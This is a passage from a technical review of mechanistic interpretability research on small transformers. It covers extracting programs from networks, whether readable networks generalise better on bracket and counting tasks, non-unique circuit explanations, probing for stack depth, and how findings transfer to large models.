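The extracted programs are far shorter than the bracket programs from transformers trained to be discrete, which were 5,406 and 9,975 lines long. The examples below give each program's length and how often it matched the network before and after the replacement with primitives.

| Task | Network | Lines | Match before primitives | Match after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
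| Most frequent letter | 4 layers, 4 heads | 3 | 98% | 100% |
| Sort | 1 layer, 1 head | 5 | 95% | 90% |
| Count | 1 layer, 4 heads | 10 | 90% | 92% |
| Count | 2 layers, 4 heads | 11 | 94% | 86% |
| Copy, no repeated pairs | 2 layers, 4 heads | 9 | 94% | 91% |
| Dyck-(1, 2) | 1 layer, 1 head | 9 | 100% | 100% |
| Dyck-(1, 4) | 1 layer, 2 heads | 4 | 100% | 99% |
| Dyck-(1, 12) | 4 layers, 2 heads | 14 | 92% | 99% |

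The second counting program is below the 90% threshold, and so is a program for the interleaved majority votes, which falls from 92% to 80%. In both cases, the more readable version is less faithful.

Programs with the same number of lines can also differ greatly in readability. Huang and colleagues extracted two nine-line programs from a network trained to copy strings without repeated pairs, one from a snapshot at step 3,300 and one from the end of training. The earlier program finds the right place to copy from by adding the results of two simple tests, whether the current token matches and whether the previous one does. The later program first combines every three neighbouring tokens into one of thousands of codes, then matches the codes. Although the later program is harder to read, the network generalised about equally well at both points, with 99.8% accuracy on the longest strings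 at the snapshot and 99.7% at the end of training.

### How much of the relation comes from the method

An extracted program has to match the network on inputs of up to 150 tokens, including those the network gets wrong. Networks often fail erratically, and a short program can't easily reproduce that, even if the network behaves regularly on familiar inputs. Some of the unreadability the method records may therefore just reflect poor generalisation.

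Huang and colleagues tested this with six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate on inputs of length up to 50 but between 0% and 50.8% accurate on lengths 101 to 150. They repeated the first stage of the extraction, in which they linearise layer normalisation and prune the network, but required a match only up to length 50. Three of the six networks now passed, while the match for the other three stayed close to zero.

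They reply that programs fitted only to the training lengths could not explain why a network fails on longer inputs, because the programs would not match it there. That is a good reason not to use such programs for diagnosis, but the claim under test is about how networks that are readable on familiar strings behave on unfamiliar ones, so the comparison up to length 50 is more relevant. In that comparison the relation is weaker but in the same direction, since extraction failed for half of these poor generalisers even on inputs they handled almost perfectly.

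The assumption about layer normalisation causes a different problem. Both hand-built two-layer networks compute averages that shrink as strings get longer, and use layer normalisation to restore the scale. A constant cannot do this, because the right correction varies with length. The method could therefore reject the hand-built network with uniform attention, even though it matches brackets perfectly at any length and has a simple description. Similarly, the five formal-language networks that generalised but for which extraction failed were all 100% accurate on the longest strings, and all needed their original layer normalisation.

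Huang and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that, when it holds, the program is faithful to the original network, even though that network used ordinary layer normalisation. The assumption also tends to hold for networks that generalise, so they think it seldom excludes a network that contains a short program. But an assumption that favours networks that generalise will help to produce the relation they report. In their favour, most of the rejected networks still needed many connections to reproduce their behaviour when pruned with the original layer normalisation in place, so linearisation was not the only obstacle.

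Most of the algorithmic tasks come from earlier work on the conjecture, and several have well-known short solutions. On a task without a short solution, such as deciding whether a string has an even number of ones, a network would probably neither generalise nor yield a short program. Comparing such tasks with easy ones therefore produces a correlation between readability and generalisation that depends only on the task. The pairs and the repeated seeds avoid this problem, so they deserve more weight than the overall totals.

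A failed extraction also does not prove that there is no program to find. Huang and colleagues accept that their method can miss a short program if layer normalisation cannot be linearised or if an MLP cannot be split into simpler parts, though they think this is uncommon. They also argue that nobody should expect to decompile a network that does not generalise, and that such failures are a scientific insight rather than a fault of the method. But this expectation comes from their conjecture, so failed extractions cannot be independent evidence for the conjecture if it is also the reason for concluding that no program exists.

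Starting from a specific program avoids part of this difficulty. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao took a three-step program for adding one to a binary number and tested whether a trained transformer carries out each step. They identified the activations that seemed to hold a step's result, swapped them between two inputs, and checked whether the output changed as the program predicts. The output matched the prediction at least 95% of the time for all three steps, while deliberately wrong programs did no better than chance. During training, agreement with the program rose abruptly from about 50% just as the network began to generalise. This supports a link between a readable algorithm and generalisation to new inputs, but the numbers had a fixed length, so it is not evidence about longer ones.

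### A transparent network for majority votes

A forum post describes an experiment with a transformer so small that there is no need to extract a program from it. Its task is to decide whether a string contains more ones than zeros. It has one layer, one head and one-dimensional vectors, with no MLP, layer normalisation or position encoding. Its attention depends on two scores, one for pairs of equal symbols and one for pairs of different symbols.

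After training, the attention score was about +0.55 for matching symbols and −0.55 for different ones, so each position gives a matching symbol about three times the weight of a different one. If 60% of the symbols are ones, a position with a one gives 82% of its attention to ones, and a position with a zero gives them 33%. On average, ones receive 62% of the attention. This slightly exaggerates the majority, and a threshold at one half then gives the right answer. The calculation depends only on the proportions, so it is the same at every length. With the Adam optimiser, all ten networks trained on strings of length 11 were 100% accurate at length 301.

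Wider networks often did worse. When trained with AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights, six of ten networks with 1,024 entries per vector failed outright, and average accuracy was about 73.5%. So the smallest networks were the most interpretable and the most reliable.

This fits the pattern in Huang and colleagues' results but adds little support, because the networks differed in size and the post contains no test of whether the wide networks that failed were harder to read than the wide ones that succeeded. Transparency did not guarantee success either. Networks with single-entry vectors performed at chance when trained with plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses the same step size for every weight, although they were just as transparent. Accuracy also depended on the training data, averaging 70.9% when about 22% of the training strings were ties with an arbitrary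 label and 95.8% when there were no ties.

The post also suggests a reason to be cautious about extracted programs. Huang and colleagues obtained the same program for the majority task from all ten random seeds, and it averages the symbols with equal weights. In the forum experiment, training never produced equal weights. Both descriptions may be right, since the networks differ. But a mild preference for equal symbols rarely changes the answer, and pruning removes whatever does not change it. An extracted program could therefore match all of a network's predictions while describing a simpler calculation than the one the network performs.

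### How far the conjecture holds

The 2025 proof guarantees success once the training strings are long enough, but does not specify how long that is. Yang and colleagues proved that for C-RASP programs with two or more layers, no algorithm can compute a sufficient length from the size of the program. For any equation in whole numbers, they construct a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols encode a solution. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. A learner can distinguish the two cases only with strings long enough to encode the smallest solution. A formula for the sufficient length would therefore limit how far anyone needs to search for solutions to any such equation, and a result on Hilbert's tenth problem rules that out.

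The problem is more tractable for transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do. For these, Yang and colleagues proved that training on strings up to a length exponential in the size of the program is always enough, and that in the worst case at least one string of such length is necessary. Both results assume a perfect learner with access to every string up to the given length, so generalising to longer inputs should be harder still with ordinary training. A short program therefore does not guarantee that training on 50-token strings will be enough, even if the conjecture is true in the limit.

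In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) checked the predictions of C-RASP and six other theories against trained networks. They trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256, using three network sizes, nine position encodings and five random seeds. They counted a task as solved if at least one network scored above 90% at every test size. On their scale, guessing scores zero for most tasks.

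C-RASP correctly predicted the results for 13 of 16 tasks, more than any other theory. This is a moderate success, since predicting failure every time would have been correct for about ten. Eight of its nine predictions of failure were correct, compared with five of its seven predictions of success. The one task that networks solved despite a prediction of failure required them to find an earlier occurrence of a token and report what followed it. C-RASP has no direct way to look up a token by its content, but softmax attention does, and Huang and colleagues' program for copying strings relies on this operation. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for some look-up tasks, a C-RASP program must be exponentially larger than the single attention head that solves them. Whether a task has a "short program" can therefore depend heavily on the version of RASP.

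Both wrong predictions of success were about brackets. Altabaa and colleagues prove that C-RASP can express Dyck-(k, m) for any number of types and any depth limit, but none of their networks generalised on bounded-depth brackets of one or two types. For one type, Huang and colleagues' networks were at least 97.4% accurate on the longest strings, but those were at most three times as long as the longest in training, whereas Altabaa and colleagues went up to eight times. Networks that count brackets by averaging may succeed at three times the training length and fail at eight, because the differences that the MLP has to detect shrink as strings get longer. There is no comparable success for two types, so the evidence that readable networks generalise better does not yet extend to brackets that need a stack.

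## What counts as understanding the mechanism

Researchers offer extracted programs, small circuits and stack-like attention plots as explanations of how a network works. Much of the appeal of these explanations is that a person could use them to predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

1. To understand a network's mechanism is to have a short description that predicts the network's behaviour.
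2. Researchers check the description on familiar inputs, and it matches.
3. The description therefore holds on unfamiliar inputs as well.

### Where the argument breaks

The definition in the first step is too weak. "Predict the partner of the most recent unmatched opening bracket" is a short description, and it correctly predicts the closing bracket that any perfect bracket network will output. But it describes only the task, so it fits the hand-built network with stack-like attention and the one with uniform attention equally well. A description of a mechanism must also specify the steps the network takes to reach its answers.

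The bracket results show that a description can match a network on familiar inputs without matching it on unfamiliar ones. Friedman and colleagues' simplified copies matched their networks on familiar structures but failed at depths 11 and 12. Testing more strings from the training distribution cannot rule out such failures. If a description matches a network on all of 10,000 random strings from that distribution, one can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 strings from the same distribution. But Dyck-(20, 10) contains no strings of depth 11, so the description could still be wrong about every string of that depth.

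The inference would be sound if the network really carried out the described steps internally and if those steps kept working outside the training range. In the hand-built network with uniform attention, the description "add the opening brackets at each depth and subtract the closing ones" is exactly true up to the depth limit. It fails one level deeper because the network has no direction in which to store the bracket. A correct reading of a network's weights can therefore reveal limits, like this one, that tests on familiar strings cannot.

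### One weight matrix, two functions

Wen and colleagues proved that no single weight matrix identifies what a network does, though some readings examine only one. Their Theorem 3 covers any target transformer with L layers and weights that are not too large, and a wider transformer with 4L layers and random weights between −1 and 1. With high probability, one can prune the random transformer, setting some weights to zero and leaving the rest unchanged, so that it approximates the target as closely as desired on inputs of bounded length and size.

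The proof builds on a 2020 result by Pensia and colleagues about sums of random numbers. Suppose the target has a connection of strength 0.37, and the random network has four paths with strengths 0.52, −0.81, 0.24 and −0.15. Keeping only the first and last gives 0.37. Each additional path doubles the number of possible combinations, so the random network can approximate a connection's strength very precisely without being enormously wide.

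Two layers of the random network imitate each layer of the target, so an L-layer target uses 2L of the random network's 4L layers. The other 2L layers only pass on their input and can sit at any depth. So for any matrix in the random network and any two target transformers, one can usually prune the random network to imitate each target while leaving that matrix identical in both pruned networks. If one target matches brackets and the other copies its input, someone who inspected only the shared matrix could not tell which pruned network it came from.

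This is an existence result. It relies on random weights and a pruning chosen for the purpose, and the proof adds a path around layer normalisation, which is hard to undo. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern which solutions exist rather than which ones training finds, so the result is no evidence that ordinary training produces such pairs. They also state that the results do not contradict work on the circuits of a particular model. The two pruned networks differ outside the shared matrix, so a researcher who traced the whole computation could distinguish them.

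The shared matrix in the proof is also rather uninformative, because it belongs to a layer that only relays information. If everything the network computes passes through that layer, ablating it could still ruin the predictions. Ablation would then show that the matrix is necessary without showing what the network computes.

Wen and colleagues give an even simpler argument about attention patterns in their appendix, with a proof they call trivial. Whatever the query and key matrices are, setting the output layer to zero produces a network that always outputs zero. This network can have the same attention plots as one that solves the task, so interpreting an attention plot requires an account of the rest of the network.

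### Many explanations of one small network

Even an explanation of the whole network may not be the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation meets the field's own criteria. They used networks without attention, small enough that they could list and test each candidate explanation.

Their first example is a small network that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers looked for explanations of the network in two ways.

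The circuit-first search deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and kept each remainder that still computed XOR perfectly. It then checked whether each remaining neuron could be interpreted as a logic gate. The algorithm-first search started with a way of computing XOR and looked for neurons that held its intermediate results. The researchers tested each match by swapping activations between inputs, as Lu and colleagues did with their program for adding one.

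One circuit can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when inputs A and B are both 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are 1. If we count everything above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes "A or B". If the cut-off is 0.7, it computes "A and B". Both interpretations fit the activations perfectly.

| Search | XOR example | Median, two neurons per hidden layer | Median, five neurons per hidden layer |
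|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 85 circuits with about 536 interpretations each | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 159 perfect matches for two algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |

The medians come from further networks trained on various logic gates. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one interpretation in the circuit-first search. Preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation did not narrow the choice to one either. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues examined only the small final layers and found 3,209 valid circuits.

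These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree about the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different sets of neurons as two incompatible explanations, and two circuits can differ by a single unnecessary neuron. But some of the disagreement is real, because the XOR network matched both of the algorithms they tried. The swapping test, which is stricter than comparing outputs, did not resolve this disagreement.

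### Whether rival explanations matter

One reply is that an explanation can be useful without being unique. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) defends explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several models of the same thing for different purposes. One way of dividing up a network might be best for controlling its outputs and another for detecting deception. Méloux and colleagues take the reply seriously and give the example of classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions.

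The pluralist reply works well for XOR if the purpose is to predict outputs, because there are only four possible inputs (ignoring the noise that the researchers added) and every valid explanation gives the right answer for all of them. With brackets, two explanations can agree on every familiar string but disagree at depth 11, where at most one can be right. Drori's pruned circuits for choosing pronouns had this problem. Pluralism also does not remove the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found, because they compared explanations with the same purpose.

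Better experiments can reduce the ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does one containing only B. They are the same size, so choosing the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them. But if the input is 0 and B is forced to 1, the full network outputs 1, while the circuit with only A still outputs 0. Forcing A to 1 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way, which leaves only the circuit containing both nodes. In larger networks, a backup path may operate only in some contexts, and finding interventions that resolve the ambiguity is still an open problem.

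Recent papers on language models reach different conclusions about how serious the ambiguity is. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. This is possible because a large network contains so many combinations of connections that some very different ones add up to nearly the same output, and Wen and colleagues' theorem holds for a similar reason.

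Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, found that different circuits can implement the same mechanism. They used a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later sees A B C and has to predict D. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, grouping the copied tokens by how common they were. The circuits contained different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the token groups recovered at least 99% of circuit performance.

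To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and the tests found different mechanisms for the two. Many studies select particular connections for a circuit but then evaluate it with every outgoing connection of the components involved. Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections.

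*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite result. It varied seven choices researchers make during an analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons in three families of language models and found that alternative groups were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

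These results are compatible because the studies varied different things. They do imply that two circuits may not be equivalent even if both pass the same test. For bracket networks, the obvious check is to run each circuit on strings that are longer and more deeply nested than those used to find it.

### Stack depth that a probe can recover

A probe gives weaker evidence than a circuit, because it shows only that information is present. In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) trained one-layer transformers with four attention heads to predict which brackets could legally come next in strings from several languages. One language contained correctly nested strings with a single bracket type. The others interleaved two, four or six such strings, each with its own bracket type, so that `([)]` is allowed. A network can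 handle these languages by keeping a separate counter for each bracket type.

The researchers then trained probes to predict the depth of each bracket type from the network's last-layer output. They used 8,000 strings of 2 to 50 tokens for training and 2,000 for validation. Accuracy was high, even for linear probes. When they replaced the true depths with random ones, accuracy fell to near chance, so the probes had not simply memorised their training data. As a further check, they compiled a hand-written RASP program for brackets into a transformer, and their probes could predict depth in that model too.

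This is good evidence that the networks' activations encode the nesting depth. It is weaker evidence that the networks use a stack, because counters are enough for these languages and no network had to remember the order in which different types of bracket opened.

Tiwari and colleagues state that they make no causal claim, and there is reason to doubt that the networks use everything the probes recover. Only a linear layer and a threshold follow the activations they probed. An opening bracket is always legal, and a closing bracket is legal if the depth of its type is above zero, so a correct prediction never depends on whether the depth is 7 or 8. The exact depth might be a by-product of averaging, since the average and the position together determine it.

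Accuracy was higher for the languages with more bracket types. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is because each counter changes less often. The counters also stay lower when six types share 50 tokens, so the probe has fewer values to distinguish. Neither explanation implies that these networks rely more on depth.

One could test whether the network uses the depth that a probe reads by changing the activations along the probe's direction. Moving the depth from 1 to 0 should make the network treat a closing bracket as illegal, while moving it from 8 to 7 should change nothing. This test is worth running because Sharma and colleagues could remove the directions their depth probe used without reducing accuracy in the harder languages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains more generally that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that later steps never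 use.

### Tests for a claimed mechanism

A researcher who claims that a network's second layer finds the top of the stack by matching depths should explain the whole network, from how the first layer calculates depth to how the retrieved bracket becomes a prediction. Without that explanation, the second layer's attention pattern could be irrelevant to the output. The researcher should also state how much of the network's behaviour remains unexplained.

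A causal intervention on the step the claim describes should also have the effect the claim predicts. At the end of `([{}`, the depth is 2 and the next closing bracket should be `]`. If the researcher changes the depth in the query from 2 to 1, attention should move from `[` to `(`, and the network should predict `)`. The same change would have no effect in a network with uniform attention. Within their depth limit, the two kinds of network can give identical answers on every string, so telling them apart requires an intervention. A random change of the same size serves as a control.

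The result of an intervention depends on whether the rest of the network can change in response. Wen and colleagues discuss two 2019 studies of language models that seem to conflict. In one, the attention heads whose removal did the most damage tended not to be interpretable. In the other, researchers removed most of the heads while training the rest to compensate, and most of the remaining heads had recognisable roles. Wen and colleagues suspect that this difference in method explains the disagreement. To test a claim about a particular network, researchers should keep the rest of that network fixed, because further training may produce a network that works differently.

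Finally, the description must predict what the network does in unfamiliar cases, including its mistakes. Correct answers are poor evidence for a particular mechanism, because every correct algorithm produces them. If a network is right 98% of the time, a person who knows nothing about its mechanism can predict 98% of its answers by assuming it is always right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* therefore proposes measuring how much better people predict a network's behaviour on new inputs with an explanation than without one.

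A description of the mechanism would be much more convincing if it predicted a network's errors as well as its correct answers. If Friedman and colleagues' networks fail on deeply nested strings because they match depths imprecisely, their wrong answers should mostly be the bracket types at neighbouring depths. If they instead favour recent brackets, their wrong answers should match the most recently opened bracket.

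*Understanding AI from the Inside* adds that a finding should be stable across random seeds and reasonable changes to the method, and that an intervention should affect the behaviour in question more than unrelated ones. It acknowledges that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary and that studies with human subjects are expensive. Partial success is still useful. Gao and colleagues, for example, predicted two kinds of failure from an incomplete description of their bracket counter.

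### From small networks to large ones

Wen and colleagues argue that their conclusions apply to larger transformers. A wider network can contain the same solutions, and a deeper one can use its extra layers to pass information on unchanged, so larger networks have at least as many ways to solve the task. If an attention pattern doesn't determine what a two-layer network computes, it won't determine what a larger one computes either.

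This argument shows that the solutions exist, but not which ones training finds in large networks. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers often find interpretable attention heads in larger transformers trained on natural language, whereas their own small bracket networks seldom had stack-like attention. How often readable patterns occur may therefore depend on the network's size and training data.

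In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, larger networks had many more valid explanations, but networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer for each gate, at least up to four gates. A large language model has far more neurons and performs far more tasks, so these opposing trends do not predict whether its behaviour will be more or less ambiguous. Méloux and colleagues concede that the problem might disappear in large models, but argue that anyone who believes this should demonstrate why. That is fair, especially since Bayat Makou and colleagues found several circuits for one task in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, though those circuits seemed to share a mechanism.

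Trott (2025) is more doubtful about transfer in general. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, he argues that the field has no settled theory of when a finding about one model applies to another, or even of what makes two circuits "the same". Two circuits might perform the same function, appear at the same stage of training, occupy similar positions, connect to other parts in similar ways, or correspond to similar regions of weight space. A finding can carry over in some of these respects but not others.

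Trott tested two of them with attention heads that look at the previous token, using nine random seeds for each of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The heads emerged at nearly the same stage in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps, and somewhat earlier in larger ones. Their positions varied much more. The consistent timing is encouraging for transferring findings between models, but looking at the previous token is about the simplest pattern attention can have, and Trott measured only where the heads attend, not what the models use them for.

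The induction circuit, which predicts repeated sequences, is the best case for carrying a mechanism from small models to large ones. Researchers worked it out in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. One head writes information about each token into the next position, and a second head uses it to find what followed the current token when it last appeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models but follows the same core principle. The circuit may recur because it helps predict almost any text. Matching twenty types of brackets to a depth of ten is a much more specialised skill, so there is less reason to expect large models to share a particular solution to it.

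How well a result transfers to larger networks therefore depends on the kind of result. If an interpretation method gives a wrong answer on a network as simple as these, researchers have reason to check it before relying on it in a larger one. A mechanism found in a small network is a hypothesis about large networks, which researchers can test by intervention. Results about how often something happens transfer least well, because they depend on the architecture, the data and the training method. Whether readable networks tend to generalise worse is a question about how often something happens, so even a clear answer for bracket networks would not settle it for language models.
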